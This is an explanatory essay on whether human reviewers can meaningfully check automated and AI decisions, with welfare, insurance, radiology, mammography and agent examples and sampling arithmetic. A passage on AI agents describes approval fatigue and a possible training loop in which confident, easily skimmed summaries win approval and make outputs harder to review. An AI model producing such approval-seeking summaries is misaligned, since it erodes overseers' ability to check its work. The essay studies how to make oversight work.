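# Human review of automated decisions when reviewers cannot check the outputs

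## What human review of automated decisions is and why it can fail

Human review of an automated decision means that a person examines the decision and can accept, change or stop it. The automated system may be an AI model or a fixed rule that compares two codes. Banks, hospitals, airlines, power stations and welfare offices all rely on some form of human review, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses of AI that the Act classes as high-risk. People who write review into rules tend to assume that the reviewer can tell a good decision from a bad one in time, but often nobody has measured whether this is true.

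In the British welfare system, for example, people who claim Universal Credit, the main benefit for those of working age, can ask for an advance before their first payment arrives. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. According to DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, requests with a high score go to an employee, who looks at all the relevant information and approves or declines the advance before any money is paid. The employee does not see the score or know that a model referred the request. DWP also mixes in requests from a control group, so the employee can infer little about a request from the fact that it was sent for review.

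DWP used to require every claimant to attend an appointment before it paid an advance. Now it pays automatically unless a fraud control picks out the request. The department says the model does no automated decision-making, which is fair for refusals, because DWP does not refuse an advance on the model's output alone. But if the model gives a fraudulent request a low score and no other control catches it, DWP pays without any employee seeing the case.

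### Before, during and after

The benefits employee gives *approval in advance*, meaning that the decision has no effect until a person agrees to it. If the employee catches a mistake, the only harm is therefore delay. DWP's own study of the model's fairness, *Universal Credit Advances Model – Fairness Assessment* (2025), puts the median delay for genuine requests at one extra day. However, the work can go no faster than the employee can review it.

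In *live monitoring*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in, as the safety driver does in a self-driving test car. Programmers who use AI agents are moving from approval to monitoring by choice. Anthropic, an AI company, studied how people use its coding agent Claude Code, which can ask permission for each step or run without asking. According to CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users let the agent approve all its own steps in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, which Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* links to complex tasks. So they had not simply stopped paying attention, but the number of interruptions does not measure how many errors they missed.

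*Audit afterwards* begins once decisions have taken effect. DWP's Targeted Case Review, for example, checks Universal Credit claims already in payment. *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (National Audit Office, 2025) reports that staff found 20% of the claims they reviewed in 2024–25 to be incorrect. The programme does not sample claims at random, so this figure is not an estimate for the benefit as a whole. By the time an audit finds an overpayment, the money has gone out and the department has to recover it. But an auditor can spend weeks on the work and can see patterns that no single case would show. The fairness assessment, which is itself an audit, found that the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff then rejected both at an equivalent rate. It also found that the model referred some age groups more often even though staff refused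 them less often. DWP decided to retrain the model.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in the UK, also took up concerns about discrimination in the model. According to the IMA's *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), it closed the matter without further action after DWP showed, partly from classified material, that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the higher referral rate, since other features of a claim can vary with nationality.

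Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide human oversight a little differently. Their "real-time oversight" covers both approval and live monitoring. Above it are a "systemic" layer, where developers watch performance over many cases, and a "compliance" layer, where officers enforce rules and contracts. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, regards real-time review as potentially the most consequential, because a person can still prevent the harm. This is true only if the person can recognise the harm in time.

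### Time, knowledge and information

A *time limit* applies when the reviewer could judge the output, but not before it takes effect or the next one arrives. The American health insurer Cigna built a system that let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds in batches. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported in 2023 from internal documents that the doctors had denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. That is 100 hours of doctors' time, whereas spending five minutes on each claim would have taken 25,000 hours. The shortage is of *review capacity*, the reviewer time available in a period for checking at the required depth. Cigna (2023) replied that the process uses simple software and no AI, that it matches a physician's codes against published coverage rules, and that it runs after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it. This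 may well lower the stakes, but 1.2 seconds is still too short for a doctor to examine a claim.

A reviewer faces a *knowledge limit* when they could not tell a right output from a wrong one however long they had. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic ran an AI model on nearly 2,000 abdominal CT scans that doctors had originally read as normal, some of them from patients later diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. AuntMinnie's *AI algorithm beats radiologists at spotting early pancreatic cancer* reports that the model detected 73% of these early cancers, against 39% for radiologists. For scans taken more than two years before diagnosis, the figures were 68% and 23%. Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist to confirm each of the model's warnings. The radiologist cannot just accept them, because in one independent group of patients the model correctly cleared only about 81% of cancer-free scans, according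 to the BMJ Group, whose journal *Gut* published the study. If one scan in a thousand held a hidden cancer, 10,000 scans would yield about seven true warnings and 1,900 false ones. If most of the early signs are invisible to a trained eye, the radiologist cannot sort these warnings by looking harder. The study compared the model and radiologists as readers of scans, and a radiologist who has been given a warning might do better than these numbers suggest, but spending more time on each scan is not the obvious solution.

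An *information limit* means that the reviewer isn't given the information needed to judge the output. From 2013, the Dutch tax authorities used an algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent childcare-benefit claims, and it treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. A civil servant had to review each flagged claim by hand but received no information about why its score was high, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and caregivers, and the scandal brought down the government.

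The British employee does not see a score either, but in this case withholding it is a safeguard. The employee has to decide whether the request is genuine, and the evidence on the claim is directly relevant to that, while a score might only sway the decision. However, the employee cannot review the model, for instance by noticing that it weighs some characteristic badly. Whether missing information matters depends on which judgement the organisation wants from the reviewer.

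The obstacles can occur together. Cigna's doctors were short of time, and the system let them reject a claim without opening the patient's file. Gaube and colleagues draw a similar division from psychology: monitoring succeeds only if the relevant cues are available and the person detects them (which too short a display can prevent) and interprets them correctly.

Organisations should find out which obstacle a reviewer faces, because each needs a different remedy. More staff or fewer cases would help with a time limit, and disclosure helps with an information limit. A knowledge limit requires a different reviewer or a different kind of check, such as a follow-up scan, and the remedies for the other obstacles can do harm. EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written vignettes, some with a machine's recommendation and an explanation. When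 the recommendation was wrong and the explanation was limited but easy to follow, the clinicians' accuracy fell significantly. They had more information but could not tell that it was misleading. A rough test is to imagine giving the reviewer a week for a single case. If they would then get it right, the problem is time. If they would still get it wrong with everything on file as well, the problem is knowledge.

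### How able reviewers still miss errors

A reviewer who has the time, knowledge and information may still fail, for reasons that psychologists were studying long before current AI systems existed. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less closely than its failures require, and so missing failures or noticing them late. *Automation bias* means giving an automated recommendation more weight than the evidence supports. In practice, the two overlap.

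Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. An *omission error* is failing to act because the automation gave no warning. A *commission error* is following a wrong automated recommendation. If DWP showed employees the risk score, declining an honest claimant because the score was high would be a commission error, and approving an obviously forged request because the score was low would be an omission error. Hiding the score makes commission errors harder to make. It does less to prevent omission errors, because most unflagged requests get no human review.

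The standard review of the experiments, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. Automation bias also affects experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams. The review concludes that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias and, if that is right, many of the measures organisations try first will achieve less than they hope.

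Live monitoring also requires *situation awareness*, which is an operator's current knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next. The benefits employee needs little of it, because a request for an advance doesn't change while someone reads it, but a safety driver needs it continuously. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. She had the authority to brake but didn't know what was happening on the road. People gain situation awareness partly by doing the work themselves, so one may expect it to fade as the *degree of automation* rises, meaning that the machine performs more of the task, from gathering information to acting on it.

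### What "meaningful" review can mean

Laws and policies often ask for review that is "meaningful", and people who agree on the word may want quite different things from it.

One purpose of human review may be to catch errors. EDPS describes roughly this purpose when it refers to involvement that improves the quality of decisions and is more than a formality. Two rates measure how well a reviewer does this. The *catch rate* is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects, and the *false override rate* is the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. If a system errs in a share *e* of cases, and the reviewer has catch rate *c* and false override rate *f*, the share of wrong decisions after review is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review lowers the error rate only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*. In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical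 hospital whose AI diagnoses 90% of patients correctly, while its doctors manage 80%. With *e* at 10%, a doctor who wrongly changes 5% of the AI's correct diagnoses has to correct 45% of the wrong ones to keep the error rate from rising.

Others use "human review" to mean that the reviewer has real understanding and authority. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort jobseekers into categories that determined how much help they received. Advisers could formally override it, but EDPS recounts that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients, performance targets rewarded staff for the number of notices, so employees who could have stopped a bad notice had an incentive to let it through.

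The word can also mean that someone answers for the result, so that a person harmed by a decision can ask for reasons, contest it and hold somebody responsible. The Dutch families had nobody who answered for the decisions about them. EDRi's *Amnesty International calls to ban discriminatory algorithms in its report Xenophobic Machines* says that when they asked what mistake they had made, they got no reply, partly because the civil servants did not know either.

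None of these guarantees the others. A minister can answer for a decision without having looked at it, and a well-informed official with full authority can still miss every error. The British scheme does reasonably well at giving the employee the evidence and the power to decide, and at letting claimants appeal, but little is known about how well employees catch errors. DWP counts a referral as correct when the employee declined the request, which tests the model against the employee's decision without testing whether that decision was right. The department's finding that the model is around three times better than random selection at identifying fraud risk relies on the same employees' judgements. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter to Parliament from the department's most senior official, reports that staff rejected around 7,000 high-risk requests over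 three years, which saved less than £5.0 million. Because DWP, he adds, has no programme of random checks to measure how many requests are really fraudulent, the number of honest requests among the 7,000 is unknown.

### The main answers

People disagree about what an organisation should do when its reviewers cannot properly check the outputs. Some think the task is impossible, as the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 about people who must monitor a machine that does the job better than they can. Others think people can design review to work, and EDPS (2026) says in a checklist for public bodies that effectiveness depends significantly on design and implementation. Another proposal is for people to check something other than each output, such as a sample, the unusual cases, or a proof that the machine supplies with its answer. Some argue that a person must answer for the decision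 regardless of how many errors they catch, because those affected are owed a human being who is responsible. Where the machine is more accurate than its reviewers, some conclude that it should act alone, and DWP already allows this whenever a request for an advance raises no flag.

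## Whether the reviewer's task is impossible or badly designed

The claim that people cannot properly check a machine that outperforms them goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from aircraft. Four years earlier, operators' mistakes had contributed to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. According to *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years* (Strauch, 2017), managers, designers and regulators responded by calling for systems without human operators. Bainbridge answered that operators remain because designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. This usually means watching the automatic control and taking over when it fails, and she argued that automation makes people worse at both tasks.

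### Bainbridge's argument

Her case against watching starts from vigilance experiments, in which researchers found that even a highly motivated person can keep effective watch for only about half an hour over a display on which very little happens. The operator therefore cannot be relied on to notice a rare fault, and the plant needs an automatic alarm. But alarms fail too, and an operator who has seen one work for months will not watch it closely either. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

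Taking over is no easier. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level in a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and corrects until the output swings around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again, unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing, and in manually controlled plants they might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who takes over from a computer in an emergency has no time to do this. Bainbridge also reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once controlled them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those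 skills.

Bainbridge saw a more serious problem in asking an operator to monitor a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than the operator: "The human monitor has been given an impossible task." When designers can fully specify a decision, a computer can make it faster than a person, weighing more variables and applying more exact criteria, so the operator cannot check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge from a higher level whether its decisions look "acceptable". But if the company uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for these decisions, the operator has no sound basis for accepting one and rejecting another.

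### What depends on speed and what on judgement

The argument about attention depends on how rarely anything happens. An operator who could diagnose any fault given enough time might still miss one in the fourth hour of a quiet night shift. The argument therefore applies more to live monitoring than to approval in advance, where the reviewer has to act on every case. Engineers can also reduce the problem considerably by adding alarms, so that the operator responds to alerts instead of watching for faults. An alarm that is independent of the system it guards will rarely fail at the same time as that system. The operator must still notice any faults for which nobody thought to build an alarm.

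Operators can lose their skills even when the machine is mediocre, if they stop doing the work themselves. A reviewer who at first lacks only the time to judge the outputs may, over the years, come to lack the knowledge. Practice is the obvious remedy, provided that the organisation still has work for people to practise on.

The claim that nobody can check the computer in real time is purely about speed. An engineer with a week, the program and a record of its inputs could work through the calculation and find where it departed from its rules. Slowing the computer down or checking its record afterwards would therefore ease the problem. The claim also assumes that there are rules to check against, as there were in the control programs Bainbridge had in mind and are in Cigna's comparison of codes. There are no such rules for the Mayo Clinic's cancer model, whose designers never wrote down what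 an early tumour looks like, so a reviewer of a model like this can only ask whether the output is right.

The remaining part of Bainbridge's argument is that the computer has better judgement than its operator. This is the only part that slowing down does not address, because the limit is the operator's knowledge. But Bainbridge concludes too quickly that the task is impossible. A computer can make better decisions than its operator on average and still make some mistakes that the operator would spot at once, such as a drug dose with the decimal point in the wrong place. The task is impossible only to the extent that the operator can't recognise the computer's errors, and being worse on average does not establish that.

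However, a more accurate machine makes the reviewer's job harder. Review lowers the error rate only if the ratio of the catch rate to the false override rate, *c*/*f*, exceeds (1 − *e*)/*e*, where *e* is the share of cases in which the machine errs. The ratio has to exceed 9 for a machine that errs in 10% of cases and 99 for one that errs in 1%. With the 1% machine, even a reviewer who caught every error would raise the error rate by wrongly changing more than about 1% of the right outputs. This version of Bainbridge's irony doesn't depend on the reviewer getting bored or losing skill. But the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. If a missed error does fifty times as much damage as a wrong change, the required ratio for the 1% machine drops from 99 to about 2, which a person might well achieve.

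### Bainbridge's own remedies

About half of Bainbridge's paper is about what to do, which readers who quote the "impossible task" tend to leave out. She wanted a plant to shut down automatically where it could do so simply and cheaply. She wanted a reliable automatic response, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within seconds, as some do in a pressurised-water reactor. If engineers could not provide one and a failure would cause unacceptable damage, she thought they should not build the plant. An aircraft in flight cannot shut down, but when a failure develops somewhat more slowly, the crew can "buy time" with responses they have practised on a simulator until they can do them without thinking.

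She also wanted automatic systems to fail in ways operators would notice. A controller that compensates for a developing fault may hide it from the operator until the process is beyond control. To keep skills alive, she suggested hands-on control for a short period in each shift, or simulator practice if managers would not take that idea seriously. The training should teach general strategies, because simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen. Operators of the most reliable systems rarely have to step in, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

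The most important remedy for reviewing decisions is to make the computer decide by methods and criteria, and at a rate, that the operator can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. A slower rate helps when the operator lacks time. Cigna's doctors could presumably have followed a comparison of codes if they had had five minutes for each claim. Methods that the operator can follow help when the operator lacks knowledge, but they sacrifice whatever the computer gained by using methods that people cannot follow. If the Mayo Clinic restricted its model to signs that a radiologist can see, the radiologist could check every warning, but the model would probably miss many of the early cancers it is valued for finding. This remedy therefore suits organisations that automated to save labour, but those that automated to get better judgement would lose that benefit.

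Even a computer that people can follow may not save them much work. Bainbridge mentions a study in which operators performed worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer too. She ended by noting that people can be impressive problem solvers when not under time pressure. Strauch judged in 2017 that the problems she described were still unresolved. That could mean that nobody can solve them, or that few organisations had been willing to pay for the solutions.

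### The case against review today

Meanwhile, governments kept writing human review into their rules. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 such policies from around the world. Some restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does, and others stress that officials keep their discretion, as Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making does. An agency can meet a ban on solely automated decisions by putting one person somewhere in the process, even if that person cannot judge the decision. More recently, in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) described human review as "quickly becoming the default answer" in the White House's AI policy framework and in US state legislation.

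Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies therefore give false assurance. This makes it easier for agencies to adopt flawed algorithms, and for agencies and vendors to escape responsibility for the harm. If this is right, requiring a useless reviewer may increase the number of wrong decisions, because an agency may adopt a risky system it would have rejected if no person were checking the results. This is plausible but hard to test, since one would have to know what the agency would have done without the reviewer.

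The claim that people cannot do the job covers several obstacles. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2025), where Green is a professor, quotes him in the *Financial Times* on reviewers who are "on a tight schedule" and have many cases to get through. An agency could ease that time pressure by hiring more reviewers. Green considers the extent to which better design would help an open empirical question. In the meantime, he would require an agency to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed human review works, before using it. The public would then have a chance to examine the justification and approve or reject it.

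AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to carry out many steps towards a goal with little human involvement, make most of this harder. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who gives an agent its task usually also has to approve its steps. Requests for approval come so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue. Unlike Bainbridge's operator, who had too little to look at, this user has far too much. To judge a single step properly, the user would have to follow the agent's written reasoning, plan, choice of tools and previous steps, which the agent produces faster than anyone can read. The user may be unable to find out even simple things, such as why the agent chose a certain tool.

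Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that people who rely on AI systems gradually lose the critical judgement and expertise needed to review them. Their evidence includes research on experienced programmers, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and users' reports of struggling to stay engaged. This evidence is weaker than the phrase suggests. A programmer who takes a shortcut may still be able to do a thorough review, and writing an essay is very different from supervising an agent. Showing that the ability itself declines would require testing the same reviewers without the AI system, before and after a long period of use.

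Mitchell and colleagues add one mechanism that Bainbridge could not have considered in 1983, because the plant controllers she described did not learn from their operators. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on users' reactions, including whether users approve of the result. If tired users approve whatever comes with a confident, easily skimmed summary, training on those approvals would produce more such summaries, making careless approval easier and later outputs harder to review. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and do not measure it.

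Mitchell and colleagues nevertheless conclude that developers and employers should redesign the work. They would have users record their own view before seeing the agent's, and have employers plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them, rotate people between tasks, drop targets that reward volume, and keep the reviewing away from anyone who gains from an approval. Many of these measures can still work when the reviewer's alertness is failing at the moment of decision. To the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan.

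### The case for better design

Those who think review can work start by asking what a reviewer needs to succeed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest answer. It assumes that the purpose of review is to reduce risk, and argues that reviewers are effective if and only if they meet four conditions.

*Causal power* means that the reviewer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A reviewer lacks it if the stop button does not work or if everyone in the office ignores their objections. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to see that a risk exists and which action would avert it. The knowledge need not be perfect. *Self-control* means being able to decide on a course of action and carry it out. Exhaustion can prevent this, as can a dull job such as watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles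 that rarely need help. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for other people's interests. A recruiter whose job is to invite only the strongest candidates has a conflict of roles if they must also correct unfairness in the software's ranking.

The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job. Sterz and colleagues add that anyone who meets the first three is morally responsible for dealing with the risk. It follows that a reviewer without power or knowledge is not. This matters to critics who suspect organisations of using reviewers to absorb blame. People in that position seem to feel the same way. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on intelligent support for overseers, participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally linked to a drone crash than those who had one.

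This account fits the known failures well. The Polish employment advisers had little causal power, the Dutch civil servants lacked epistemic access, Robodebt's targets worked against fitting intentions, and the Uber safety driver's job strained self-control. These reviewers failed because their employers had given them the wrong job or withheld what the job required, not because the machine's judgement was beyond them. Sterz and colleagues also cite cases in which operators caught a machine's errors.

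Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, go further and argue that complex systems work only because people keep adapting to what the designers failed to foresee. In one hospital study they describe, anaesthetic teams had to reconfigure a new monitoring display before each operation so that they could follow rapid changes in blood pressure. Their other main example is the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed twice after software pushed its nose down. The pilots did not know the software existed, and the manufacturer had insisted that pilots moving from earlier 737s needed no new training, so the crashes are poor evidence that pilots cannot supervise automation.

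But Hollnagel and Dekker also doubt that better design will solve the problem. Designers work from an idea of how people do a job, which always differs from the real work. A procedure that specifies exactly what to check will cover the errors its designers imagined, but may leave reviewers less free to notice others. Hollnagel and Dekker argue from examples and do not show how often people adapt successfully to what designers missed, so their article gives more support for letting reviewers use their judgement than for relying on them.

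A larger difficulty is that the four conditions define success without showing that anyone can achieve it. The official who hasn't seen the file and the radiologist who cannot see the tumour both lack epistemic access. An employer can fix the official's problem in an afternoon, but no interface will supply what the radiologist lacks, even though the account identifies it correctly. One can therefore accept everything in Sterz and colleagues and still agree with Bainbridge about some jobs. Designers also have only partial control over whether reviewers have fitting intentions. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) concedes that designers may not be able to stop people with ill intentions, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely.

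Even reviewers who can manage the task may not know whether their work has any effect or what standard to apply. In a field study, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 students over three months. The tutors knew the subject, could skip most of the 2,493 interactions, and had to comment on at least five conversations a week, which they found manageable. For about the last three weeks they used an interface with six changes, of which they particularly liked a filter for choosing conversations and a way to share interesting ones with each other. However, they remained unsure whether their work had any effect, as their comments had led to only one update of the assistant. They also noticed that they contradicted one another about how the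 assistant should behave, and asked for a common standard.

Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can show reviewers where they disagree but cannot decide for them what counts as an error. Someone in charge has to decide that. Otherwise a catch rate is meaningless, because there is no agreed set of wrong outputs to catch. This problem is separate from a shortage of time, knowledge or information, and the tutors would have faced it even with a week to review each conversation. The study is small and measured what the work was like, not how many errors the tutors found, so it cannot show whether the better interface improved their review.

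### What would settle the disagreement

The two sides disagree partly because they have different goals in mind for the reviewer. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when a machine fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the pair outperforms either alone, which is the most demanding. Skill decay most directly threatens the reviewer's ability to take over, while a machine's superior judgement threatens the reviewer's ability to detect its errors. Gaube and colleagues believe better design can help, but they accept that real-time review may be infeasible for systems of many interacting AI agents, which might need limits built in before they are used.

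An organisation could test whether reviewers are able to recognise the machine's errors by giving them the full file and unlimited time on past decisions whose correctness has since been established, such as scans of patients whose later health is known. If reviewers change right outputs as often as wrong ones, their changes carry no information, and no redesign of the schedule or the screen will help. If they do well under these conditions but badly at the normal pace of work, the task in that job is badly designed rather than impossible. The answer will surely differ from one job to another, which is a reason to distrust general claims that human review works or doesn't.

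People also disagree about whether the ability lasts. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes an indicator for each condition of effective review. For this one, the indicator is how many planted faults a reviewer catches without the machine's help, measured at intervals. Comparing reviewers who regularly do the task by hand with those who never do would show whether practice is enough to prevent the decline. A reviewer who misses faults in daily work but finds them without the machine still has the skill but has stopped paying attention, so extra training would be the wrong response.

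Organisations that bought the machine to save money may also be unwilling to pay for good review. A useful check is to compare the time a competent reviewer needs for a case with the time reviewers actually get. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* takes the strict position that if a decision has to take effect sooner than a competent reviewer could judge it, the machine should act within limits set beforehand instead of waiting for approval. If most workplaces give reviewers a fraction of the time they need, it will not matter much that well-designed review is possible.

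Experiments cannot settle what to do while such evidence is missing. Sterz and colleagues warn against either dismissing human review or writing it into law before anyone has made clear what effective review is. Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, and that seems the better rule where a wrong decision can ruin a family, as in the Dutch case. DWP could not meet that burden with figures that treat its employees' decisions as correct. A second team would have to investigate a random sample of those decisions, including approvals, before the department could count the employees' review as a safeguard.

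## Checking samples, exceptions and proofs instead of every output

A second team could investigate a random sample of DWP's decisions to measure how often the ordinary process goes wrong, which would take far fewer investigations than trying to catch every mistake. Some people want to base all human review on this idea. Reviewers who cannot properly check every output would spend their time on what they can check, or leave the first reading to another AI system. All of these approaches save time, but some do not help a reviewer who could not recognise an error in the first place.

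### Random samples

If a system makes an error in a share *p* of its outputs and a reviewer picks *n* of them at random, the chance that all *n* are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that the sample contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a system that errs once in a thousand outputs and a reviewer who reads 100, that chance is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. An organisation that reads 100 outputs a month would therefore draw a sample with no errors in roughly nine months out of ten. It would have to read about 3,000 outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

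Reviewers can use the same formula to work out how much a clean sample proves. They usually find the error rate *p* at which a clean sample of *n* outputs would occur only 5% of the time, by solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If reviewers find no errors in 300 outputs, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%.

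The total number of outputs does not appear in the formula, so sampling suits large volumes. A sample of 3,000 bounds the error rate almost as tightly for a million decisions as for fifty thousand. But the number of errors that may remain does depend on the total. If DWP investigated 3,000 of its 1.4 million yearly advances and found nothing wrong, the bound would be 0.1%, which would still allow 1,400 wrong decisions. That may be tolerable for small loans but not for doses of a dangerous drug. Sampling also corrects only the cases in the sample. Its main use is to help someone decide whether to keep, repair or withdraw the system. Before seeing the result, they should choose the error rate at which they would act.

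Official guidance can be loose about sampling error. The British government's testing framework for AI, one of 37 policy documents that Yorke (2026) analyses in *Beyond accuracy*, gives an example threshold under which reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. If reviewers accepted 41 outputs out of 50, the system would pass at 82%, but the share of all its outputs that they would accept could easily be between 69% and 90%.

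All of this assumes that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only a fraction *c* of errors, they find errors at the rate *cp*, so a clean sample bounds *cp*, and the bound on the error rate *p* becomes 3/(*cn*). For a clean sample of 300, that bound is about 2% if reviewers catch half of all errors and about 10% if they catch a tenth. If they catch none, a clean sample of any size is uninformative. Sampling therefore helps reviewers who lack the time to check every output, but not those who lack the knowledge to recognise errors. It can, however, make a more expensive check affordable. A hospital could not order a follow-up scan for every patient its model clears, but it might order them for 300 and compare the results with the model's.

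The sample also has to be random and recent. Auditors who pick claims that look odd to them will learn only about odd claims. A clean sample from March is poor evidence about a model that the supplier updated in April.

### Exceptions

Most outputs in a random sample are correct, so reviewers spend most of their time confirming right answers. *Routing* avoids this by sending them only the cases that seem to need review. An organisation can route by risk, for instance by referring every payment above a certain amount, or by confidence, referring every output to which the model gives a low score. Both methods help when reviewers are short of time. However, a model can be confident and wrong, and routing by confidence never sends those errors to a reviewer. A fixed payment threshold does not depend on the model's confidence, but it misses errors in smaller payments. Where a model estimates the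 risk, as at DWP, errors in cases it wrongly rates as low risk also go unreviewed.

Yorke tested how much the share of outputs referred to reviewers depends on technical details. She had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, sort 1,200 questions that members of parliament had put to the British prime minister into 21 policy topics, and compared its labels with those of human coders. She tried eight set-ups that an agency might reasonably choose between, which differed, for example, in whether the prompt included examples. With every set-up, the labels matched the coders' between 68.2% and 70.3% of the time. But when she applied the same rule to all eight, referring any output with a score below 0.99, the share referred ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. For an office with 10,000 outputs a week, that is the difference between 90 cases and 4,100, so a technical choice few managers would ask about could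 determine whether the reviewers can keep up.

Under the default set-up, the rule referred 36.0% of outputs, and the model agreed with the coders on 83.6% of the rest, compared with 69.6% of all outputs. The rule therefore picked out many of the errors, but about a third would have escaped review. When the model wrote out its reasoning before answering, the rule referred only 0.9% of outputs, and about 98% of the errors would have escaped. Yorke took the score from a point in the text that could come before the final label, so it may not have measured confidence in the label, and the result does not show that reasoning makes models overconfident. But an agency that moved the rule from the first set-up to the second could go on telling the public that people review its uncertain outputs, even if reviewers saw very few of the errors.

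Another common method is to run several versions of a system and refer the cases on which they disagree to a human reviewer. Yorke's eight set-ups disagreed on 291 of the 1,199 questions they had all labelled. On another 191, all eight gave the same label but the human coders had chosen a different one. These shared errors make up more than half of the default set-up's errors, and a reviewer who saw only the disputed cases would never see them. Some may not be errors, since the coders' labels are open to argument. For example, the coders filed a question about a women's refuge in financial crisis under law and crime, though social welfare seems just as reasonable. Yorke did not observe any reviewers, so her study measures which outputs would reach a person, not what the person would do with them.

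Much stronger evidence comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,915 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI system sent each examination to one or two radiologists and helped them detect cancers. Early results summarised in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) showed that AI-supported screening cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44% and detected 29% more cancers.

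The most important question for routing is whether single readers missed cancers that a second reader would have found. The researchers therefore counted interval cancers, which *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) defines as cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the rates as 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports a 16% lower rate of invasive interval cancers with AI. According to the medical reference service epocrates, screening correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups, so the radiologists did not find more cancers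 simply by recalling more women.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents the difference in interval cancers as a 12% reduction. That is accurate arithmetic, but the rates amount to about 82 women against 93, and the researchers designed the trial to test whether AI-supported screening was worse by more than a set margin. It is safer to conclude that the routing did no harm and saved a great deal of work.

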